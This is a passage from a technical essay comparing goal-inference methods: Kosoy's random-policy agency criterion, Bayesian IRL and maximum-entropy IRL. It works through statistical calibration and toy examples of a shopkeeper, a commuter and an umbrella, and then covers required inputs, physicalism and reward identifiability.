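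The last step, a union bound, holds because the weights of a simplicity prior add up to at most 1. A random policy therefore has a probability below one in a thousand of reaching a score of 10 bits for some goal, and below one in 10^18 of reaching 60 bits. These bounds make more concrete the requirement that the top score be well above zero before an observer ascribes any goal. The result doesn't depend on Z_U, so it holds for continuous values too.

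The same argument applies to A′, Kosoy's measure based on the tail probability, and gives a partial result towards her conjecture about programs with random input. Suppose a program of n bits turns coin flips into policies. A program made entirely of coin flips begins with those n bits with probability 2^−n, so the Solomonoff baseline assigns any set of policies at least about 2^−n times the probability that the program assigns it. The probability that the program outputs a policy with A′ ≥ n + c is therefore at most about 2^−c, so the expected value of A′ is at most n plus a constant. This doesn't settle the conjecture for ADAM, which can be larger than A′.

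Rejecting the null hypothesis makes it implausible that the policy came from the baseline, but doesn't establish that the agent has the goal U. A recording of a skilled driver's movements would score as highly as the driver. Several related goals can also have tiny tail probabilities at once, and choosing between them requires comparing likelihoods.

### Why 1/T_U overstates the evidence

A tail probability of 0.05 does not mean that the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the goal, and statisticians have long warned against reading p-values this way. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) considers a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have no real effect. Of the drugs with a p-value near 0.05, at least 23 percent, and typically close to half, have no effect, whereas odds of 20 to 1 would imply about 5 percent.

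A p-value near 0.05 is rare under the null hypothesis that a drug is useless, but it isn't very common when the drug works either. In simulations with normally distributed data, values between 0.04 and 0.05 are at most 3.7 times as frequent for effective drugs as for useless ones. A strong drug usually produces a much smaller p-value. A p-value also includes the probability of more extreme results, which didn't occur. In the same way, T_U includes the probability of every policy that does better than the observed one. If a commuter cares about saving time but her policy beats only slightly more than 95 percent of random policies, she has failed to find any of the policies in the top few percent.

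Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe evidence in terms of betting. An *e-value* is the payoff of a bet against the null hypothesis, per unit staked, where the average payoff is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio against a fully specified null hypothesis always meets this condition. For the hypothesis that an agent with goal U produced the policy, the ratio is P(π | U) / ξ(π), and its average under ξ is

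Σ_π ξ(π) · P(π | U) / ξ(π) = Σ_π P(π | U) = 1

The average of 1/T_U under ξ is Z_U, which is 2.08 for the four-policy commuter. A likelihood ratio must average 1 under the baseline, so 1/T_U can't be one unless Z_U is 1. Dividing 1/T_U by Z_U gives the likelihood ratio between the threshold demonstrator and the baseline.

The excess comes from choosing the threshold after seeing the policy. If an observer fixes a threshold C_j in advance, the likelihood ratio is 1/C_j for policies that meet it and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1 over random policies. For a given policy, the largest such ratio is 1/T_U, reached when the threshold equals the policy's own level. The rule in *PreDCA* therefore assigns each goal the degree of selectiveness that best fits the behaviour, but omits Z_U, the correction for choosing it afterwards.

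Vovk and Wang also prove that a decreasing function f turns every p-value into an e-value if and only if its integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. The integral of 1/p is infinite, and they call 1/p "ideal (but unachievable)". No such function can exceed 1/p anywhere. One can equal it at a chosen p-value α only by taking the value 1/α for all smaller p-values and 0 for larger ones, which is again the bet with a fixed threshold.

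One family that works is κ·p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. Sellke and colleagues pick the κ that makes the evidence against the null hypothesis strongest, which gives odds of 1 / (−e·p·ln p) when p is below 1/e. This is an upper bound for the family, but it is not a valid e-value because κ depends on the data. Vovk and Wang get a valid e-value by averaging over κ. The table compares these with the corrected likelihood ratio for 1,000 equally likely policies without ties, where Z_U is 7.5.

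| Tail probability | 1/T_U | Divided by Z_U | Sellke and colleagues' bound | Vovk and Wang's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 13 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 134 | 53 | 21 |

The figures in the third column can exceed the bound in the fourth because they rely on no tail probability being below 0.001. The general formulas must allow for smaller probabilities, which limits the values they can assign to larger ones. Sellke and colleagues recommend calibrating p-values when there is no explicit alternative to the null hypothesis, and comparing the two hypotheses directly when there is one. The threshold demonstrator provides an alternative, so an observer should divide by Z_U where it is finite.

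The correction removes only a small fraction of a large score. A score of 100 bits remains at least 93 bits after division by Z_U if C is 2^−100, and about 88 bits under Vovk and Wang's average. Vovk and Wang note that researchers in algorithmic randomness mostly ignore such small corrections and treat 1/p as an approximate e-value. Kosoy's measures already leave constants undetermined, but this correction grows with the logarithm of the score.

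Neglecting Z_U matters more when an observer combines evidence. The product of independent e-values is an e-value, but values of 1/T_U average more than 1 under random choice, so their product averages even more. Suppose an observer scores the commuter separately in ten situations, each with two equally likely roads, then multiplies the results. Each Z_U is 1.5, so the product averages 1.5^10, or about 58, for a commuter who chooses at random. If the observer scores the ten situations together, the average is about 5.

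Averages of e-values are also e-values, even without independence. With the correction, the simplicity-weighted sum over goals of 1 / (Z_U · T_U) therefore has an expected value of at most 1 under the baseline, so it reaches 2^c with probability at most 2^−c. Kosoy's third measure, A″, averages 1/T_U over goals and machines without the correction. If Z_U is infinite for even one goal-machine pair, that average has an infinite expected value, so this argument gives no guarantee for A″, although the union bound gives one for A′.

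When values are continuous, Z_U is infinite, so the observer has to choose a different prior over thresholds. Any decreasing function f with an integral of 1 corresponds to such a prior. For example, κ·p^(κ−1) describes an agent that accepts every policy with probability κ and otherwise accepts only the top fraction q, where q has density κ·q^(κ−1). This makes the likelihood well defined again, but the observer has to choose κ or average over it, as with β in the Boltzmann model.

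## The three methods on one example

A shopkeeper answers yes or no to each of ten orders, and no answer affects any other, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies. To keep the counting simple, the baseline ξ gives them all the same probability. She says no to the seventh order and yes to the other nine. An observer considers four utility functions, with complexities picked for illustration.

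| Utility function | K in bits | T_U | g in bits | Z_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per yes | 3 | 11/1024 | 6.54 | 4.76 |
| One point for yes to the first order only | 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One point per answer that matches hers | 12 | 1/1024 | 10 | 4.76 |

If the goal is one point per yes, eleven policies, including her own, do at least as well as hers: the one with ten yeses and the ten with nine. If the goal is to accept the first order, half of all policies achieve it. Under a constant utility, every policy ties. Only her own policy gets full marks under a contrived utility that gives one point for each answer matching hers.

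### What each method infers

The random-policy criterion weights each function by 2^−K / T_U. The function that gives one point per yes has a weight of 1024 / (11 × 8) = 11.6, and the others have weights of 0.06, 0.5 and 0.25, so one point per yes gets about 93 percent of the total. Dividing by Z_U, the sum that turns these weights into a proper likelihood, lowers its share to about 80 percent. Most of the difference goes to the constant function, whose Z_U is 1.

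For Bayesian IRL, let β be ln 9 per point. A Boltzmann demonstrator then gives the better answer with probability 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If she wants one point per yes, her ten answers have probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387. This is 39.7 times their probability under random choice, 1/1024, a gain of 5.31 bits. The gain is 0.85 bits for the first-order goal, 0 for the constant and 8.48 for the contrived function.

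| Utility function | Prior alone | 2^−K / T_U | Divided by Z_U | Boltzmann, β = ln 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per yes | 19% | 93% | 80% | 89% |
| Yes to the first order only | 5% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Constant | 76% | 4.0% | 16% | 8.9% |
| Matches her answers | 0.04% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The methods agree on the goal, and the remaining differences are small. They shrink further if the observer refits β for each goal. The gains for the last three functions then become 1, 0 and 10 bits, equal to their values of g, because she is perfect by the first-order goal and the contrived one, and a large β predicts perfect behaviour. Only the goal she pursues imperfectly gets a different score, 5.31 bits against a g of 6.54. The scores differ because the tail probability in effect spreads the probability evenly over the eleven policies that do at least as well as hers, while the Boltzmann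 model also gives some to policies with eight yeses or fewer.

Maximum-entropy IRL doesn't need β in advance. Suppose its only feature is the number of yeses. The expected number of yeses under the fitted model must then be nine out of ten, so each yes has probability 0.9 and the weight on a yes is ln 9, or about 2.2. This matches the β assumed above because ln 9 is the value that fits nine yeses in ten. Because the orders don't affect one another, the demonstrator models based on Q* and Q_soft give the same predictions.

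With a separate weight for each order, no finite set of weights fits best. Let every weight have size w, positive where she said yes and negative where she said no. The model gives her answers a probability of 28 percent at w = 2, 93 percent at w = 5 and 99.95 percent at w = 10, so increasing w always improves the fit. The weights therefore grow without limit and describe a shopkeeper who wants to give exactly the answers she gave. The allowance for sampling error that Ziebart and colleagues describe prevents this growth by penalising large weights. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of weight, each weight has size ln 9. But the signs still match her answers, so the result is the contrived function again, with β = ln 9. The penalty limits how strongly the model favours her answers but doesn't lead to a shorter explanation of them.

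### How fragile the agreement is

The contrived function loses in the table because its description takes 12 bits, about ten to list her answers plus a little overhead. But "yes to all except the seventh" is a shorter description. If "yes to all" takes 3 bits, naming the exception adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3, for a total of 6.3. The contrived function ties with one point per yes at 6.46 bits under the random-policy criterion and at 6.17 under the Boltzmann model, so at 6.3 bits it would narrowly win under the first and narrowly lose under the second.

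A reply in the discussion of *PreDCA* makes a more sweeping claim about uniform baselines. With more than two available actions, a contrived function's weight would grow without limit, because each further action it specifies adds one symbol to its description and divides T_U by the number N of available actions. This counts each symbol as one bit, but choosing one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, which exactly cancels the gain unless the behaviour has a pattern, as the shopkeeper's does.

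The simplicity prior for ξ from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* would change the result. If the policy "always say yes" also takes about 3 bits, its baseline probability is about 1/8, so g for one point per yes is at most about 3 bits and the score g − K is about zero or less. She would not count as an agent by that standard, because ten orders are too few and the best policy is too simple. The criterion gives such a confident answer in this example because the baseline is uniform.

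Repetition separates the methods further. Suppose the same ten orders arrive on three days and she gives the same answers each time. The random-policy criterion scores the policy rather than the record of her answers, so if a policy is one fixed answer to each order, the score stays the same. The Boltzmann likelihood is cubed. Her refusal of the seventh order favours the contrived function over one point per yes by 9 to 1 each day, or 729 to 1 over three days. The prior favours one point per yes by 512 to 1, so the contrived function is now ahead, with about 59 percent of the posterior.

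This isn't obviously a mistake, since someone who refuses the same order three times may well have a reason. But the calculation assumes that lapses on different days are independent. If she misread the seventh order once and kept refusing it because of that, her refusals on days two and three are no further evidence that she has a reason.

### One order worth 100 points

Now suppose the candidate goal gives 100 points for accepting one large order and 1 point for each of the other nine. A perfect shopkeeper earns 109 points, and random answers earn 54.5 on average. The table shows the scores of three policies under this goal.

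| Policy | Points | g | Boltzmann gain, β = ln 9 | Boltzmann gain, β refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses one ordinary order | 108 | 6.68 | 5.46 | 5.47 |
| Refuses only the large order | 9 | 1.00 | −308 | 0 |
| Accepts only the large order | 100 | 1.00 | −20 | 0.73 |

In the first row, the ten policies that accept the large order and at least eight of the others do at least as well as hers, so the tail probability is 10/1024. In the second row, all 512 policies that accept the large order do better than hers, so 513 policies, including her own, do at least as well. Her refusal of the large order lowers the score by 5.7 bits.

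Because only rank counts, the score would be the same whether the large order were worth 10 points or a million. The last two rows of the table are 91 points apart, but their scores differ by less than 0.003 bits, because one policy has 512 policies at or above its level and the other has 513. But accepting the last ordinary order, worth one point, raises g from 6.68 to 10. The essay *How to measure optimisation power* similarly objects that Yudkowsky's measure, on which g is modelled, measures how hard a solution is to find by random tries and not how good it is.

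*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for the stakes. It measures the share of the default expected utility, with utility counted up from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Applied to policies here, this gives 5.69 bits for refusing an ordinary order and 0.06 for refusing the large one, so the costly mistake removes nearly all the credit. But as the essay notes, the result depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome can't happen. Adding an impossible outcome worth −10,000 points would raise the 0.06 to 0.99, which is close to g.

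### Where −308 comes from

With β fixed at ln 9 per point, a Boltzmann demonstrator refuses the large order with a probability of about 9^−100, or roughly 4 in 10^96. The refusal lowers the total by 316 bits, and the nine correct answers raise it by fewer than eight. Each extra point at stake lowers the total by another 3.17 bits, so it would be −23 bits if the order were worth 10 points and −3,161 if it were worth 1,000. Gleave and Toyer consider it an advantage of the maximum-entropy model that even imperfect demonstrations have a nonzero probability. The demonstrations here do too, but a probability this small rules the goal out for any practical prior.

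An observer using either method would conclude that she probably doesn't value the large order at 100 points. Under the random-policy criterion, her answers favour a goal of one point per yes over the 100-point goal by about 47 to 1. Other evidence could outweigh that, such as her saying afterwards that she had misread the order. Under the Boltzmann model the factor is 2^314, which is too large for such an explanation to outweigh.

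Nobody is that reliable. People do take more care when more is at stake, but β was set from mistakes over single points, and the model applies it to stakes a hundred times larger. If the observer sets β so that she gets the large order right nine times in ten, the refusal leaves a gain of −2.2 bits, but the model then predicts that she answers the ordinary orders almost at random.

Refitting β gives the opposite extreme. Her 9 points are fewer than the 54.5 that random answers earn on average, so if β can't be negative, its best value is 0 and the gain is 0. The observer concludes that her answers have nothing to do with the goal, although she accepted all nine ordinary orders. Her score ranks in the middle of all possible sets of answers, even though it is far below their average.

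Maximum-entropy IRL with points as its only feature goes slightly further, because its weight can be negative. The model's expected total matches the observed 9 points when the weight is −0.030. The large order then has a 4.6 percent chance of being accepted and each ordinary order a 49 percent chance, and an observer would read the weight as a faint dislike of points. Separate features for the large order and the ordinary ones would let the method account for the nine accepted orders, but both weights would again grow without limit, in opposite directions.

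### How much of the contrast is about the method

Much of the gap closes if the Boltzmann observer is less sure of β. Suppose the observer puts half the prior weight on β = ln 9 and half on β = 0, where the agent answers at random.

| Likelihood | Refuses an ordinary order | Refuses the large order |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold demonstrator (1/T_U divided by Z_U) | +4.3 bits | −1.3 bits |
| Boltzmann, β = ln 9 or 0 with equal weight | +4.5 bits | −1.0 bits |
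| Boltzmann, β = ln 9 | +5.5 bits | −308 bits |

The first two rows nearly agree. Both models assign some probability to a shopkeeper who doesn't care, which limits how strongly any behaviour can count against a goal. For the threshold demonstrator the limit is log₂ Z_U, or 2.3 bits here (Z_U for this goal is 5.07). So the random-policy criterion is lenient towards costly mistakes both because it ignores the size of the loss and because its prior over selectiveness includes complete indifference. The prior accounts for most of the 307-bit difference between the first and last rows, and Bayesian IRL can reproduce its effect by putting a prior on β. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that the evidence should also be conditioned on their version of β, but they treat it as a fixed parameter for simplicity.

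They also rule out ε-greedy demonstrators, which make serious and trivial mistakes at the same rate. If the shopkeeper answers one order in ten wrongly, regardless of its value, the gain is 5.31 bits whichever order she refuses. Bayesian IRL can use this model too. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the framework accepts any model of the demonstrator, with each giving a different likelihood. The −308 therefore comes from the Boltzmann model with a fixed β.

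Other models fall in between. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) gives the demonstrator one inverse temperature for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out, so a person can plan well but execute badly. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers attitudes to risk, assumes only that the agent picks the option it prefers with at least some minimum probability above one half. Its proof that the observer finds the right preference holds whatever pattern the mistakes follow, but too high a learning rate makes the posterior overconfident.

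In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study more generally how far a wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward. They prove that when actions are continuous, a model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a very wrong reward, but their construction changes the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. If the true and assumed behaviour both satisfy a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the relative entropy between the two behaviours. In their experiments with gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

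That reassurance doesn't apply to the shopkeeper, because relative entropy is very sensitive to rare large errors. If she slips on one order in ten regardless of its value, the Boltzmann model with β = ln 9 predicts her slip rate exactly for ordinary orders and is off by only ten percentage points for the large one. Yet the relative entropy for that one order is 31 bits. Under the same model, it would be below one bit only if she slipped on fewer than about one in 300 large orders.

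## What each method must be given

In the shopkeeper example, the observer knew the shopkeeper's answer to every order and what each answer led to, and had a short list of possible goals. In practice someone has to supply these inputs, and the methods differ in which ones they need.

### A whole policy or a record of behaviour

The random-policy criterion needs a complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arose, whereas the IRL methods need only a record of behaviour. The criterion needs the whole policy because T_U depends on V_U(π*), an expectation over every history that ζ allows, and most of those histories never happen. Kosoy acknowledges in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a whole policy is hard to obtain, since watching a person over time doesn't show what they would do in counterfactual scenarios.

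To apply the criterion to a finite record D, one can average over the ways to complete it. The probability of the record given a goal U is the sum of the probabilities of all the policies that agree with it. With the likelihood ξ(π) / (Z_U · T_U(π)) from earlier, this gives

P(D | U) / ξ(D) = E_{π∼ξ}[ 1/T_U(π) | π agrees with D ] / Z_U

where ξ(D) is the probability that a random policy agrees with the record. The left side measures how much better the goal predicts the record than the baseline does.

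Suppose the observer sees only the first five of the ten orders, and the shopkeeper accepts them all. These answers are consistent with 32 policies. If the goal is one point per accepted order, 1/T_U is 1.6 for the policy that refuses the remaining orders and 1,024 for the one that accepts them. The average over the 32 policies is 54.5, and dividing by a Z_U of 4.76 gives odds of 11.5 to 1 for the goal over random choice. For a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = ln 9, the same five answers give odds of 18.9 to 1, and the observer needs no assumption about the other five.

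The baseline now also fills in the missing answers. The one completion in which she accepts everything accounts for 59 percent of the average, so a baseline that made that completion less likely could change the result considerably. In *PreDCA* the agent is a program, which determines an action for every input. But an AI that infers the program from what it has seen still has to choose among programs that differ only in situations it hasn't seen.

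### Known dynamics and their substitutes

The original versions of both IRL methods assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities. These are often hard to estimate well from the observed behaviour alone. For example, a commuter who always takes the back road leaves no data about the motorway.

*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Dimitrakakis, 2014) extends Bayesian IRL to unknown dynamics without estimating a model of the dynamics. It presents two algorithms. The first estimates preferences and the policy together and uses approximate dynamic programming. The second uses the same parameters for the policy and the value function, so it needs no dynamic programming. In experiments, the two algorithms performed nearly as well as methods that were given the dynamics, and sometimes better.

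Much recent work is on offline IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, defines this as the setting in which the dynamics are unknown and the learner can't interact with the environment any further. Methods that do without known dynamics need something else instead:

- **A fitted model.** *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a method by Zeng and colleagues that fits a transition model to the recorded data, then alternates between solving for values in that model and adjusting the reward. Under restrictive assumptions, the squared error in the reward is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the amount of data, plus a term for the error in the model. Four times as much data halves the first term, but the second shrinks only if the model improves.
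- **The quality of the demonstrators.** The offline version of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses the recorded next states directly, but it also needs to know how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. If nobody knows, the user has to pick a figure. A larger one leaves more rewards possible, and a smaller one requires the demonstrations to be closer to optimal.
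- **Human preferences.** *TROFI* (2025) takes a fixed set of recorded transitions without rewards. It learns a reward from people's preferences between trajectories, labels the recorded data with that reward, and trains a policy on the result.
- **Control over the environment.** In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the dynamics under which it observes the expert. Where experts are scarce or new environments are expensive to set up, an offline variant chooses the whole sequence before the expert demonstrates anything.

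The random-policy criterion needs a model that covers more of the environment. To find T_U, the observer has to evaluate random policies, most of which behave nothing like the agent. A random driver may turn onto roads that the commuter never uses, where a model fitted to her trips is least reliable.

### Beliefs and goals can compensate for each other

In the criterion, ζ is also the agent's own belief, which may differ from how the world works. Standard IRL assumes that the agent's belief is correct, so it can infer the wrong goal. For example, it may conclude that the commuter dislikes motorways when the real reason is distrust of the traffic report.

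Suppose that carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 1 and keeps her completely dry. If she thinks the chance of rain is 20 percent and getting wet would lower her utility by 10, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she takes it. If she thinks the chance is 40 percent and getting wet would lower her utility by 5, the expected loss is again 2. Every policy has the same value under both interpretations, so T_U and the Boltzmann likelihood are also the same. Watching her on more days like this one won't distinguish the interpretations, and only the prior can favour one over the other.

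The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 20 percent when it is really 40. An observer who knows that she expects to lose 2, and who assumes her belief is accurate, will infer that she loses 5 by getting wet. On a day with a 15 percent chance of rain, an assistant relying on that figure would leave the umbrella behind, since the expected loss of 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 is less than she loses by carrying it. But she really loses 10 by getting wet, so the expected loss is 1.5 and the umbrella is worth taking.

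ADAM searches over beliefs as well as goals, so it must handle this ambiguity. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that some joint changes to the belief and the utility function produce an equivalent decision problem, and suggests trying to recover only their product. In the example, the probability of getting wet times its disutility is 2 either way. That product is enough to predict her choices, or to choose for her according to her own beliefs, but the assistant with the better forecast needs to know the disutility by itself.

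ADAM's complexity penalty favours simpler combinations of belief and goal. Kosoy points out that if the observer fixes ζ instead, the score is stable under changes to the language used to measure complexity, but not under changes to ζ.

An observer can separate beliefs from goals by finding situations in which one of them is known. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) starts with tasks whose rewards are known. It assumes that the user follows the maximum-causal-entropy model and fits the dynamics that the user seems to believe in, which may differ from the real ones. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the user wants in new tasks. Suppose the observer lends the person with the umbrella a raincoat and charges her 4 if it gets wet. That day, she cares only about this charge and the burden of carrying the umbrella, which she counts as 1. She will carry it if she thinks the chance of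 rain is 40 percent, because the expected charge is then 1.6, but not if she thinks it is 20 percent, because the expected charge is then 0.8. The method works only if the user's beliefs are the same in both kinds of task.

People may also plan with a simplified picture of the world. In the "inverse construal" problem of *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), the demonstrator plans with dynamics that are simpler than the real ones, and the observer must account for this. For example, the observer should not conclude that a commuter is avoiding a side street the commuter has forgotten about. Cognitive scientists have studied how people make similar inferences. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2011 model by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum of how people attribute beliefs and desires jointly.

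If the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, her choices are evidence about the environment too. A driver who wants to save time but avoids the motorway probably knows that it is slow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) estimates rewards and transition probabilities together, and accounts for how the demonstrator's policy determined which transitions appear in the data. On a synthetic MDP and a transfer-learning task, the method made both estimates more accurate and used the data more efficiently.

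### The list of possible goals

The original form of maximum-entropy IRL considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features the observer has chosen. Later versions represent the reward with neural networks. Bayesian IRL accepts any family of rewards for which the observer can state a prior.

Kosoy's ADAM considers every computable utility function of the agent's actions and observations. A computable utility function must be continuous, which means that a long enough finite history determines the utility to any desired accuracy. This rules out a utility function that equals 1 if a lamp stays lit forever and 0 if it ever goes out, because no finite history can establish that the lamp will never go out. A discounted version, in which later failures matter less, would qualify. ADAM also excludes goals about things the agent never observes, such as the number of people with malaria.

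Leaving the true goal off the list can produce a confident wrong answer. Suppose the shopkeeper accepts every order from a local customer and refuses all others, and six of the ten orders are local. An observer considers only two goals, that she likes saying yes or that she likes saying no, with β = ln 9. The shopkeeper's six acceptances and four refusals favour the first goal by 81 to 1, although she has neither preference. Maximum-entropy IRL with the number of yeses as its only feature gives each yes a weight of 0.41 and treats the refusals as noise. If nine of tomorrow's ten orders are local, the fitted model will predict six acceptances, but she will accept nine.

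The random-policy criterion can help the observer notice this problem. With a uniform baseline, the utility function that gives one point per yes has a g of 1.4 bits and a complexity of 3, so it scores −1.6. The constant utility function scores higher, at −1, so the observer has no good evidence of a goal. If the list included the goal of accepting local orders and refusing the rest, and that goal took 6 bits to describe, it would score 10 − 6 = 4. Bayesian IRL can help in a similar way if the observer adds the hypothesis that the agent has no goal, as Orseau and colleagues did with their mixture of devices.

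A missing hypothesis can also distort what an observer learns about the listed hypotheses. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that sees one bit a day and has a correct hypothesis about the even days but none about the odd days. Bayesian updating may fail to find the right hypothesis even for the even days, because the bits from odd days favour the wrong ones. Similarly, if the observer's features include only minutes, a commuter who takes the back road for its scenery will seem to care less about time than she does.

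### The baseline as the counterpart of β

In Bayesian IRL, β determines how strongly behaviour counts as evidence for a goal. In the random-policy criterion, this strength depends largely on the baseline ξ. Suppose the original shopkeeper, who accepts nine orders out of ten, is compared with policies that accept each order independently with some fixed probability.

| Probability that a random policy accepts an order | T_U for one point per yes | g in bits |
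|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 110 million | 26.7 |
| 50% | 0.011 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.4 |

Nine acceptances are strong evidence of a goal if random policies usually refuse, but almost no evidence if they usually accept. A baseline drawn from real shopkeepers' behaviour would therefore measure how this shopkeeper differs from the others, and would barely detect a goal they all share. Bou and colleagues' comparison of two language models had the same limitation.

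An observer can estimate β from the behaviour but can't safely estimate the baseline ξ the same way. The baseline that makes the observed policy π* most probable gives it all the weight. Every policy drawn from that baseline is then π*, so T_U is 1 and g is 0 for every goal. A baseline that gives almost no weight to π* or to policies that do at least as well can make g arbitrarily large. The observer therefore has to choose ξ without looking at π*.

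Kosoy's preference for a simplicity prior limits this freedom. By the invariance theorem, switching between two such priors changes g by at most a constant number of bits. The choice may not matter much for an agent with thousands of bits of agency, but it could decide the result for the shopkeeper, whose scores are only a few bits.

### Where the agent ends

All these inputs require the observer to know which events are the agent's observations and actions. In IRL the researcher usually settles this by defining the states and actions. For a human being, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several candidates: light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical potentials at the boundary of the brain or the cortex. It also asks whether a person's inner monologue should count. An AI that receives signals from sensors on someone's muscles might also learn to treat the sensors, rather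 than the muscles, as the person's output.

The physicalist version of the criterion takes the agent's source code and a hypothesis about the whole universe as inputs. The hypothesis describes the physical world, the outputs of programs, and how the two are related. The *bridge transform* then determines which programs the universe runs.

Kosoy explains on AXRP that the test for whether the universe runs a program compares how the physical world would look if the program had different outputs. The universe runs the program if the world would look completely different, while nothing shows that it does if the world would look the same. If the possibilities partly overlap, the amount of overlap determines a probability. Suppose a lamp would be lit with probability 90 percent if the program output 1, and 30 percent if it output 0. The two distributions overlap by 40 percent, so the universe runs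 the program with a probability of at least 60 percent.

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with the multiplication 7 × 9. The universe doesn't run this computation if nothing physical depends on the answer. That would be true only if nobody had ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, done it in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

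The same test locates the agent, so nobody has to specify in advance where its body ends or which sensors belong to it. Under a given hypothesis, the agent sees a red room if changing how its program responds to one would change the world.

The physicalist version also defines goals differently, in terms of which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. An agent can therefore care about a stranger's happiness without observing it, if the stranger's mind is among those programs. But the original theory imposed a *monotonicity constraint*, which meant that, other things being equal, an agent could never prefer that a program not run. The bridge transform could establish that a program was running but never that it wasn't, because a more detailed description of physics might always reveal further computations. Agents in this theory plan for the worst case, so an agent that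 wanted to prevent a computation would always have to assume it was running.

This is a serious restriction for inferring human goals. Many people would prefer that a life of pure suffering not exist, and no utility function that obeys the constraint can express this. Their true goal would be missing from the list, however much data the observer had. Ogren's essay removes the constraint with a new "conservative" bridge transform, which can also establish that a program isn't running. But Ogren notes that, given complete ignorance about how computations and physics are related, the new transform yields the confident conclusion that they are unrelated.

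Kosoy has also argued that the physicalist version is far from purely behavioural, even though it scores policies. The agent in this theory has a computer, and its policy includes which programs it runs and how it reacts to their results, so two agents that treat the outside world identically can have different policies. Kosoy compares the use of the computer to the agent's conscious thoughts. But the observer then has to specify which of the agent's actions count as running which program, and Kosoy suggests that the complexity of this specification may also need a penalty.

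### The inputs side by side

| Input | Random-policy criterion | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A complete policy, or a record and a way to complete it | Recorded states and actions | Average features of recorded trajectories |
| Environment | The agent's belief ζ, including about situations that only random policies reach; ADAM searches over beliefs | Transition probabilities or a substitute; the agent normally shares the observer's model | The same as for Bayesian IRL |
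| Possible goals | All computable utility functions of actions and observations | Any family of rewards with a prior | Weighted sums of chosen features, or a neural network |
| Preference among goals | A simplicity prior | A prior that the observer chooses | None, or a penalty on large weights |
| Standard for judging behaviour | The baseline ξ, chosen in advance | β, fixed, estimated or given a prior | The size of the fitted weights |
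| Boundary of the agent | Chosen actions and observations; in the physicalist version, source code, a hypothesis about the universe and a specification of how the agent uses its computer | Chosen states and actions | Chosen states and actions |

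## Which differences between rewards each method cannot see

Some rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, so even an observer with unlimited data and correct inputs can only narrow the reward to a set of candidates. This is called *partial identifiability*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out that set for the usual models of the demonstrator. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same result in the intended application.

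### Shaping and redistribution

There are two kinds of change to a reward that none of the methods can detect. They are easiest to understand if the reward may also depend on the next state s′, so that a step earns r(s, a, s′).

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999, assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves:

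r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the commuter walks to work, either directly or through a café, and γ is 0.9. If the café has a potential of 10 and every other place has a potential of 0, entering the café earns 9 more than before and leaving it earns 10 less. She leaves one step after entering, so discounting reduces the loss to 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the gain. If she stays in the café forever, she loses 1 on every further step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. Her behaviour therefore can't show whether she likes entering cafés and dislikes leaving them or doesn't care about cafés.

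On any trajectory, all the potentials cancel except the first state's, so the total becomes U(h) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so shaping doesn't affect its choices. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

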